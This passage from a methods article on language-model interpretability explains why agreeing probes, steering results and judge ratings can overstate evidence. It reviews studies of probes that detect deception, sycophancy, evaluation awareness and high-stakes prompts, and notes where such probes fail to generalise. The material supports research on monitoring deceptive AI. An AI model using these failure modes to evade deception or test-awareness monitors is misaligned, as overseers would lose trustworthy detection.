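Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten queries but every conversational test item. This rules out format as the whole explanation, but the four groups still came from recognisable sources, and the probe was evaluated on items from those same groups. Neither probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two safety test sets, which suggests that even the second had not learned to detect tests in general.

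### Different estimators, same activations

Researchers can also change the method and keep the examples. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared two common ways of finding a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems, labelled as reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, labelled as factual recall, and roughly matched the two groups for length.

Two directions, the difference between the class averages and the weights of a logistic-regression probe, each classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly at their best layers, with an AUROC of 1.00. The cosine between them averaged about 0.85 across layers, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Nabi argues that this agreement is stronger evidence of a simple separating structure than either result alone, because one method only takes averages while the other can find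 any direction that separates the classes.

Training a linear probe and taking the difference between class means are closely related methods. The dot product of the probe's weights and the mean difference is the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes, so the cosine between the two vectors is positive for any probe that scores the right class higher on average. When gradient descent trains a logistic regression from zero weights on classes of equal size, its first step points exactly along the mean difference.

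How far the directions diverge depends largely on how the activations scatter within each class. Suppose that in the toy network the sound number varies around its class average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the letter number with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is normal and the two numbers vary independently, the best linear weights are proportional to the gap between the class averages divided by the variance:

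sound: 2 / 0.2² = 50

letter: 2 / 0.1² = 200

The cosine between the probe direction (50, 200) and the mean difference (2, 2) is 0.86, and both directions classify ordinary nouns almost perfectly. Yet the probe gives the letter four times as much weight as the sound, even though the network does not use the letter.

When two reasonable estimators give similar directions on the same examples, the estimate is stable and less likely to be a quirk of the fitting procedure. But both methods estimate the difference between the labelled groups, whatever that difference is. If the label is wrong, more data will only bring their estimates closer together on the wrong variable. In Nabi's data, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that a single direction separates these groups of tasks, not that it represents reasoning in general.

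Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes combined the same two estimators with different ways of pooling a text's tokens: using the last token, averaging them all, or learning a weight for each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five probes.

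| Behaviour | Held-out data of the training kind | Other data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 0.95–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 (AI Liar), 0.55–0.71 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.89–1.00 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.93–0.98 | 0.80–0.88 |

The deception probes learned from pairs in which the same true statement followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. AI Liar is built similarly, with identical answers in different contexts, and most of the probes did well on it. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers differ, and all five probes did badly. Their agreement on data with identical text did not predict this. The probes may have learned the wrong variable, or the model may represent deception poorly. Bajwa and Poesio suspect the model's size is the cause, and note that a similar probe reached 0.96 on Roleplaying in a model with 70 billion parameters.

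A probe for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, could score well by detecting only whether a reply repeats what the user said. Sycophantic replies do this, but so do 29% of the candid replies in the training data, because the user was right in those cases. Such a probe would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% of candid replies and tie with the 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. All five probes beat that on the same kind of data as in training, so they had probably learned more than repetition. On the other data, which consisted of arithmetic questions, repetition alone could explain scores of 0.80 to 0.88 if the share of honest agreement was similar. Bajwa and Poesio note as a limitation that sycophantic replies were not compared with honest agreements alone, where detecting repetition would not help.

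Probes that agree when used to detect a behaviour can still have different effects when used to steer the model. On AI Liar, the mean-difference and logistic-regression probes that averaged over tokens had AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97. Bajwa and Poesio added each probe's direction to the model while it judged whether a transcript was deceptive. Adding more of the mean-difference direction moved the model's answers slightly towards those it gave for deceptive transcripts, while adding more of the logistic-regression direction moved them slightly the other way. Both effects were less than a tenth of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, but they don't support the idea that the two probes had found the same cause.

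### A layer chosen for one signature

Researchers often look for the layer where one signature is strongest and measure the others there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a broader habit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When a method gives promising results at one level, such as neurons or circuits, researchers tend to assume that the phenomenon itself is organised at that level.

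Sahoo and colleagues chose layer 32 because their probe did best there, then examined the clusters at the same layer. If a linear probe separates three groups perfectly, the groups must lie apart in some directions, so we should expect fairly tidy clusters whatever the groups represent.

Using the same layer for every signature can also make signatures disagree, because the best layer for one may be a poor layer for another. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers for detection and steering separately. Detection worked best at layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. The choices overlapped only for deception, with detection at layer 12 and steering at layers 11 to 15. The failure to steer reasoning at layer 32 of 40 may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to the nature of reasoning.

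Choosing layers separately makes the signatures less dependent on each other but doesn't make them independent. Bajwa and Poesio used the mean-difference direction for both choices, and they note that this slightly favours that direction in later comparisons. Reporting every layer avoids the problem, as does selecting a layer for each signature on separate data. If the selected layers then match, that is itself some evidence.

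### One judge

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's free-form replies. Bajwa and Poesio used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how strongly each steered reply showed the intended behaviour and how coherent it was. They did not compare its ratings with human ones. At one steering strength, replies scored 9.7 out of 10 for sycophancy and 2.9 for coherence, while the steered model's judgements of transcripts moved away from sycophancy. The steering may have produced crude deference, or Haiku may have mistaken incoherent text for sycophancy. Haiku did not rate all incoherent text as sycophantic, since stronger steering destroyed coherence without raising the sycophancy score.

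The labels can also come from a judge. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, generated the high-stakes training examples and labelled the conversations used as the harder test. If GPT-4o tends to mistake alarming vocabulary for high stakes, a probe that tracks alarming vocabulary will do well on both. Human ratings of a sample would help detect this. Some behaviours can be labelled without a judge. For example, a short program can check whether a reply repeats the user's wrong answer to a sum.

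### Agreement when nothing has been learned

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues got an equivalent result from BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. The untrained network showed two signatures of representing sentiment. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

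The number of tests may explain some of the correlations, since a hundred tests at the 5% level give about five false positives. The probe, however, probably succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so words such as "awful" and "wonderful" still leave different traces in the activations. In that case the activations do contain information about sentiment, but the network has not learned to represent it. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because it would also destroy the real link between the words and the sentiment.

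Méloux and colleagues therefore compared the trained BERT with 20 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The test was coarse. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer had to beat every copy to count as significant. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers passed the test, so the comparison can still detect something training has added.

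More varied methods might not have exposed the problem. Méloux and colleagues collect earlier findings that several other techniques also give plausible results on random networks. The techniques include maps of which inputs matter most to an output, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many features that are rarely active), and methods that match a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm. A researcher could apply all of them to an untrained network and get several positive results.

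## Measuring the variance that signatures share

A paper's methods section may reveal that two signatures share an ingredient, but it seldom reveals how much of their agreement comes from it. When each signature gives a number for every example, a researcher can measure the overlap. The number might be a probe's score, or the amount by which an ablation changes the model's answer to a prompt. The procedure has four steps:

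1. Compute every signature on the same examples, leaving out any that helped to fit or select a signature.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of signatures across all the examples.
3. Calculate the correlations again within each label class, for example among vowel nouns alone and then among consonant nouns alone.
4. Break the correlations down into what the signatures share and what each one contributes by itself.

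Fresh examples matter because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training labels perfectly. Two probes may then agree on the training examples only because both reproduce the labels. The procedure doesn't work for a signature that gives one number for a whole network, such as the dimensionality of a cluster, because a correlation can't be computed from a single value.

### Perpendicular directions, correlated scores

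A probe with weights w₁ gives an activation h the score w₁·h + b₁. The constant b₁ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect correlations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance of the score is w₁ᵀΣw₁, where ᵀ means writing the column of weights as a row so that the product is a single number. The covariance of two probes' scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

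correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Papers more often report the cosine between the two weight vectors, which is the same formula without Σ. The cosine therefore contains no information about the activations the probes are applied to.

Suppose activations have two coordinates with this covariance matrix:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

One probe has weights w₁ = (1, 0) and another has weights w₂ = (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But the covariance of their scores, w₁ᵀΣw₂, is the off-diagonal entry of Σ, which is 0.9. Both scores have a variance of 1, so their correlation is also 0.9, and each score predicts 81% of the variance in the other.

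Probes with a high cosine can also have uncorrelated scores. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 100, probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the covariance of their scores is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.

The two measures always agree when every coordinate has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which studies a test for social bias in word vectors, treats this as roughly the condition under which a cosine reliably measures association. Language models are far from meeting it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that their activations from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The remaining dimensions hardly affect any score, but they count fully towards a cosine. Two random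 directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so random variation in the probes' weights on the remaining dimensions can pull the cosine of two similar probes towards zero.

The same study shows that perpendicular probes can detect the same thing. The researchers trained a probe on several kinds of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified truth accurately in every domain.

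Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compared the score correlation with the cosine on 24 datasets. Mahalanobis cosine similarity is their name for the formula above. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and measured its AUROC on the others. They then fitted a straight line to predict that AUROC from the probe's similarity to a probe trained on the target dataset. Across all eight combinations of model, layer and subject, the line accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC with the score correlation, and between 6% and 72% with the cosine.

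The score correlation's success is not very surprising, because the probe trained on the target dataset separates the classes so well that its score is almost the label. A probe whose scores correlate with the label will have a good AUROC, and the paper derives the near-straight line from this kind of reasoning. The cosine's poor results are more informative, since researchers often use cosines to decide whether two probes have found the same thing.

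Rescaling each coordinate separately does not solve the problem. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte kept only the variances and discarded the covariances, the share of variation explained on general language benchmarks fell from 94% to 0.2%. Rescaling does reduce the instability caused by extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), raw cosines between directions in two related models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the part of the data used, and the researchers chose not to interpret these cosines.

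### Agreement beyond the label

Two scores can be highly correlated without being redundant, because both track the label. Suppose half the examples have the label +1 and half have −1. Two probes each output the label plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the noise is independent between probes. Each score has a variance of 2, one unit from the label and one from the noise. The covariance is 1, all of it from the label, so the scores correlate at 0.5. Among examples that share a label, only the noise varies, and the correlation is 0. Someone who looked only at the 0.5 might discount the second probe, even though its errors are independent of the first probe's.

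For two classes of equal size, the covariance matrix splits in the same way. Ying and colleagues state the standard result:

Σ = Σ_within + ¼δδᵀ

The covariance of two scores is w₁ᵀΣ_within w₂ plus a label term, ¼(w₁·δ)(w₂·δ). Here Σ_within is the average covariance inside the classes, and δ is the difference between the class averages.

The label term grows as the probes separate the classes better. Suppose the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes is four times the standard deviation within each class. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.998. The scores of two such probes for the same label correlate at 0.8 across both classes even when their errors are unrelated, so any two good probes for one label will have strongly correlated scores.

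The within-class correlation shows whether the probes' scores share any variance that the label doesn't explain. In the toy network, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the sound number and 0.1 for the letter number, scores from the mean-difference direction and the best linear probe correlate at 0.998 across ordinary nouns and 0.80 within each class. A vowel noun that scores unusually high on one usually scores unusually high on the other.

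Two good probes can have a high within-class correlation because labels are often cruder than the variable they stand for. For example, some deceptive replies are more deceptive than others, and both probes might give those replies higher scores. But the probes could equally be responding to length or vocabulary. Within-class correlations are also noisy in small samples. With 40 examples in a class, unrelated scores typically correlate at about 0.16 in either direction.

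A low within-class correlation is easy to overinterpret. In the toy network, a probe that reads only the sound number and a probe that reads only the letter number correlate at 0.98 on ordinary nouns and at 0 within each class. The second probe doesn't read sound, so the two aren't separate confirmations that the network represents vowel sounds, although the zero correlation can make them look that way. The first letter always agrees with the label on these nouns, so holding the label fixed also holds the letter fixed.

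Within-class correlation is an imperfect substitute for conditional independence because it holds fixed an example's label rather than the truth of the claim. It can show that two probes share noise or an extra variable, but it cannot detect a confound that matches the label perfectly.

### Breaking down the correlations

With more than two signatures, a researcher can start by finding the principal components of the correlation matrix. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised signatures that varies most, given that the squared weights add up to one. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most, under the same constraint, while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of signatures.

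If six signatures all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 and each of the other five is 0.2. The first component accounts for 5/6, or 83%, of the variance. The calculation doesn't identify what the signatures share, which could be the claimed variable, an artefact or the label. If they are the accurate probes with unrelated errors described above, all six eigenvalues will be 1 within each class.

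When the researcher suspects a particular cause, a partial correlation can test it. This is the correlation that remains between two scores after subtracting what a third variable predicts about each of them:

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the third variable. If two probe scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with the length of the text, their partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22, so length could account for most of their agreement. Text length is easy to measure exactly, but when a confound is harder to measure, such as how alarming a text sounds, measurement error leaves some of its influence in the partial correlation. Sahoo and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, in which the third variable largely coincides with the one under study and subtracting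 it removes real signal.

Commonality analysis asks how much of an outcome the signatures explain separately and how much they explain in common. For signatures A and B, let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains:

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

Each of the two earlier probes, which read a ±1 label plus noise, explains 50% of the label's variance alone, and together they explain 67%. About 17% is unique to each probe and 33% is shared. If their noise were correlated at 0.8, the two together would explain only 53%, with less than 3% unique to each. Splitting the variance this way comes closer than a correlation does to measuring how much a second signature adds.

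The result depends heavily on which examples the researcher includes. Suppose half the nouns in a test set for the toy network begin with a vowel sound, the first letter agrees with the sound for 90% of them, and each signature is simply +1 or −1. The sound signature explains all the variation in the network's choice of "a" or "an", and the letter signature explains 64%. Since the letter can't add to what sound already explains, 64% of the variation is shared, 36% is unique to sound and none is unique to the letter. If the test set included only nouns whose first letter and sound agree, each signature would explain all the variation, all of it would be shared, and the analysis couldn't show which one the network uses.

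The shared part can be negative. Suppose A equals the label plus independent noise of equal variance, and B equals that same noise. A alone explains 50% of the label's variance and B alone explains none. Together they explain 100%, because subtracting B from A recovers the label, so the shared part is −50%. A signature that looks useless alone can therefore make another more informative. With k signatures, the analysis produces 2ᵏ − 1 parts. Six signatures give 63, so a researcher might group similar signatures before running the analysis.

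### The effective number of signatures

A convenient summary would be the number of uncorrelated signatures that would carry as much information as the correlated set. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) defines a similar quantity for datasets, the number of perpendicular dimensions that would give the same overall pattern of covariation. Formulas for such a number give different results because they preserve different properties. The table shows the results of three formulas for six signatures with pairwise correlations of 0.8.

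| Estimate | Formula | Result | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) | 1.2 | Finding how precise an average of the signatures is |
| Participation ratio | (sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues | 1.43 | Finding how many dimensions the variance is spread over |
| Nyholt's formula | 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k) | 2.8 | Correcting a significance threshold for several tests |

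In these formulas k is the number of signatures, ρ is the correlation between each pair, and Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues.

The averaging estimate assumes that all the signatures measure the same quantity equally well and that their errors correlate at ρ. If each error has a variance of 1, the average of k signatures has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent signatures has an error variance of 1/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective number, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.8, adding more signatures of the same kind can never raise this number above 1/0.8 = 1.25. Because the formula concerns errors, ρ should be measured within each class. Six accurate probes that correlate at 0.8 only because they all track the label have an effective number of 6 for this purpose, but using their overall correlation would wrongly give 1.2.

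The participation ratio is 6²/(5² + 5 × 0.2²) = 36/25.2 = 1.43. It doesn't assume that the signatures measure the same thing, but it treats all variance alike, whether it comes from the claimed variable or from noise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio is also highly biased when the sample is small.

*A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium* (Nyholt, 2004) applies the formula to genetics. Geneticists test many variants for a link to a disease, and neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so tests on them partly repeat one another. With six independent tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/6 = 0.008. For six tests correlated at 0.8, the variance of the eigenvalues is 3.84, the formula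 gives an effective number of 2.8 tests, and the threshold becomes 0.05/2.8 = 0.018. If the formula overestimates the number of tests, the threshold is too strict, which errs on the side of caution. Someone using the formula to count pieces of evidence would instead overstate how much evidence they have.

Geneticists don't agree on one formula. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) lists Nyholt's and three alternatives. For the same six signatures, the alternatives give 2.0, 3.3 and 6. All four formulas give 1 when the tests are exact copies and, with rare exceptions, k (the number of tests) when the tests are uncorrelated, but they differ for correlations in between. In the paper's simulations, the most robust method used the correlations directly to combine the p-values, without first estimating an effective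 number of tests.

None of these figures measures how many independent arguments support a claim. In the earlier worked example with the 0.1 artefact, which triggers all three signatures at once, the signatures correlate at 0.44 when the claim is false. The averaging formula gives 1.6 effective signatures, the participation ratio gives 2.2 and Nyholt's formula gives 2.6. But the joint likelihood ratio is only 5.06, equivalent to 1.17 independent signatures with a likelihood ratio of 4 each. The formulas use pairwise correlations, which don't determine how often all three signatures give false positives together.

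The formulas also take no account of whether a signature bears on the claim. Six random number generators have an effective number of six.

### Six self-related states in five models

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, use cosines to support a claim about independence. They argue that language models have six distinct internal states concerning their own situation, and that these states influence how the models reason. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with the same question in both prompts but a different framing before it.

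| State | Positive framing | Negative framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be marked | A friend is asking casually |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert in mathematics | The model is small and often wrong |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | It is only practice |
| Computational effort | Give the answer immediately | Take time and show the reasoning |
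| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise, factual answer | Explore the topic freely |

They trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer to tell positive prompts from negative ones, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested four Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, and Llama-4-Scout. With the best layer for each state, average accuracy was 63% in the smallest Qwen model, 85% in the next, about 100% in the two largest, and 74% in Llama.

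Li and colleagues compared the weight vectors of the six probes to test whether the probes reflected one underlying factor. The largest cosine in any model was 0.25, and the average absolute value was below 0.06 in every model. They concluded that the six states are structurally independent.

The perpendicular probes in the examples above show why this doesn't follow. Li and colleagues don't report correlations between the probes' scores, overall or within classes, so readers can't tell whether the six scores rise and fall together. The cosine of 0.25 between evaluation awareness and intentionality in the 14-billion-parameter model is also much too large to be due to chance, since random directions in models of this size typically have cosines between about 0.01 and 0.03.

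The comparison also mixes layers. The appendix gives cosines between probes taken from each state's best layer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, most of the best layers are between 4 and 6, but the best layer for audience expertise is 18. A model may represent the same variable along different directions at different depths, so a low cosine across twelve layers doesn't show that two variables differ. In that model, every cosine involving audience expertise is at most 0.02 in magnitude, compared with an average of about 0.09 among the other five states. The difference in layers may explain this gap, or audience expertise may be more distinct. Comparing the audience-expertise probe at layer 5 with the others would help to distinguish these explanations. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the appendix gives cosines for only three of the six states.

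Another of the paper's results suggests that the states overlap. For each state, Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation for negative prompts from the average for positive prompts, then ran a principal component analysis on the six differences. A single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance, depending on the model. They attribute this component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the trained probes isolate a separate direction for each state within that shared structure.

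Their explanation is doubtful because both prompts in every pair contain a framing, so anything that marks a prompt as modified should largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. A consistent difference across several pairs, such as formality, would be a better candidate. But the component may not be shared. Longer difference vectors have more influence on principal components, so if one of six perpendicular vectors were ten times as long as the others, a single component would explain about 95% of the variance. Scaling the six vectors to the same length before the analysis would rule that out.

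If the differences really are similar, perpendicular probes can still give similar scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with within-class variances of 10 and 1. The average difference is (10, 1) for state A and (10, −1) for state B, so the differences have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing by the variances gives the best linear weights, which are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. These probes are perpendicular, but their within-class scores correlate at (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.82. The probe for A would distinguish positive from negative prompts for B with an AUROC of 0.97. The pattern that Li and colleagues found, one dominant component and near-zero cosines, can therefore occur when two probes are nearly interchangeable.

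Li and colleagues offer two further experiments in defence of their account. In the first, they applied the probes, without retraining, to short factual questions from SimpleQA. They report an average accuracy of 81% across the Qwen models, though the four averages in their appendix (68%, 94%, 80% and 75%) have a mean of 79%. They argue that a probe that had learned a shortcut specific to mathematics questions would have failed on SimpleQA.

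The transfer test does show that the probes work with new questions. But a probe could hardly have learned to rely on the question, since each question appeared equally often with both framings. A more serious concern is that the probes may respond to the wording of the framings, which the test can't rule out because it used the same framing templates. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the effort probe was already perfect at the output of the first layer, where one would expect to find traces of wording. New phrasings of each state would test this. Even if the probes passed, transfer to new questions can't show whether the six states are separate, because six probes for one general variable would transfer too.

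Some of these accuracies also seem to rest on very few examples. Li and colleagues describe 400 examples per state, with a fifth of them held out. Yet every layer-by-layer accuracy listed for the largest Qwen model and for Llama is a multiple of one seventh, as if the test had seven examples. Every transfer accuracy for these two models is a multiple of one quarter. With seven examples, random guessing would get at least six right at one layer in 16, so taking the best of Llama's 48 layers could easily produce an average of 74% by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the largest Qwen model, whose probes were perfect at many layers in a row.

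The other experiment used steering. Li and colleagues had already steered with one direction at a time on mathematics questions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 44% when they steered towards high self-assessed capability and 25% when they steered away from it, a difference of three questions out of 16. Across all 30 combinations of state and model, the behaviour score for the intended state rose in 15, fell in 12 and didn't change in three. They then added all six directions at once while the models answered 16 SimpleQA questions, expecting all six behaviour scores to rise. Five rose in the 30-billion-parameter model and four in the largest. They take this as evidence that the states can be controlled independently.

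Over all five models, however, only 16 of the 30 scores rose, when coin flips would give about 15. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least one of the five models would see at least five of its six scores rise 44% of the time. The six scores also aren't separate measurements, because a change in one feature of the text moves several of them. Longer answers raise the scores for capability and risk, shorter ones raise those for effort and intentionality, and mathematical notation or section headings affect several scores.

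A joint increase would be weak evidence of independence, because six directions that all made the model more formal could also raise several scores. Li and colleagues argue that combining such directions would have no more effect than using one alone, or would degrade the text. But they tested single directions on mathematics questions and the combination on factual questions, so their results don't allow that comparison.

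## Telling one variable from several related ones

When two signatures of deception rise and fall together, both may track deception, or both may track something broader, such as a hostile tone, a difficult question or an unusual prompt. To tell which, a researcher has to measure something other than deception and check whether the signatures track that too.

Joshi and colleagues tested existing deception probes on honest texts that kept surface features typical of deception. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation. Two such probes could agree closely on ordinary lies even if both detected only that a sentence is false.

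Psychologists say a measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods meant to measure the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not track things it isn't supposed to measure. The deception probes fell short on discriminant validity. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on social-science measures built from numerical summaries of texts, recommends discriminant checks as the best way to catch a measure that only tracks topic or style.

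### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed examining convergent and discriminant validity together. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of methods.

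For a language model, the traits could be deception and sycophancy. One method could be a probe score, and the other a behavioural effect, meaning how much ablating a separately estimated direction for the trait lowers the chance of a deceptive or sycophantic reply. Each measure gives one number per prompt, so the researcher can correlate the measures across prompts as in the previous section.

Methods add variance of their own. Both probe scores might rise with the length of the prompt, for example, and both ablations might have larger effects on prompts where the model was undecided. Suppose each measure has a variance of 1, with a share t from its trait, a share m from its method and the rest from noise. Let φ be the correlation between the two traits, and suppose the methods' contributions are unrelated to the traits and to each other. The correlations are then

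same trait, different methods: t

different traits, same method: tφ + m

different traits, different methods: tφ

With t = 0.6, m = 0.1 and φ = 0.25, the traits separate well:

| | Deception probe | Sycophancy probe | Deception effect | Sycophancy effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception probe | 0.70 | | | |
| Sycophancy probe | 0.25 | 0.70 | | |
| Deception effect | **0.60** | 0.15 | 0.70 | |
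| Sycophancy effect | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The diagonal shows reliability, the correlation between a measure and a repeat of it, perhaps on paraphrased prompts. The bold values are the same-trait correlations across methods. With t = 0.2 and m = 0.6, the method dominates:

| | Deception probe | Sycophancy probe | Deception effect | Sycophancy effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception probe | 0.80 | | | |
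| Sycophancy probe | 0.65 | 0.80 | | |
| Deception effect | **0.20** | 0.05 | 0.80 | |
| Sycophancy effect | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Campbell and Fiske's main criteria are that the bold values should be clearly above zero, above the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and above the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The first matrix meets all three. In the second, 0.20 is higher than 0.05 but far below 0.65, so the deception probe correlates more strongly with the sycophancy probe than with the other measure of deception.

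Now suppose both traits are mostly one broad variable, such as how unusual the prompt is. With φ = 0.95 and the first matrix's values of t and m, the same-trait correlation is still 0.60, but different traits correlate at 0.67 within a method and 0.57 across methods. Someone who measured only deception would see 0.60 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

Dividing the correlation for different traits and different methods by the same-trait correlation gives an estimate of φ, which is 0.25 (0.15/0.60) in the first matrix and 0.95 (0.57/0.60) in the broad case. The estimate is too high if the two methods share a source of variance, such as prompt length.

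### Model outputs and benchmark scores

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to text from language models that simulated users with assigned personalities, measuring six facets of personality by three methods. The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests, so checking only convergent validity would have passed almost all of them, but only 68% met all three criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always met the criteria. The weakest facets were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which psychologists usually treat as parts of one broader trait, openness.

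In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied a looser version of this approach to the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, without using probes or activations. They set aside eight benchmarks because the scores barely varied or the answer format caused problems, then correlated the models' rankings on the other 48. The benchmarks were not designed to combine every concept with every method, so the researchers compared average correlations within and between concepts instead of filling in a complete matrix.

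Rankings on knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with rankings on other knowledge benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively. Desai and colleagues don't take the weak correlations as proof of bad tests, because a word like "bias" may cover several things.

Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers reduced score format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

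The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure bias using short social scenes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might answer "John" through prejudice or through careless reasoning. Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average, as an earlier study had suggested they would. Desai and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.14 for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, which correlated more strongly with knowledge. But they chose the DecodingTrust-Fair hypothesis after seeing the same correlations they used to test it, so its p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

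They also note that they didn't remove general ability, which could make capable models do well on many unrelated benchmarks. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, shows how much a general level can matter. It examined judgements, made under five protocols, of whether nine symptoms could be assessed. Judgements of the same symptom correlated at 0.738 across protocols, and judgements of different symptoms correlated at 0.309 within a protocol. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, these figures fell to 0.620 and −0.069. Most of the correlation between different symptoms therefore came from differences in participants' overall levels. But subtracting the average also pushes correlations downwards, so the negative value doesn't show that the symptoms are negatively related.

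Another drawback of correlating across models is the small number of models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared two personality questionnaires and found correlations of up to 0.53, none of which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Probes avoid this problem because a researcher can score thousands of prompts in a single model.

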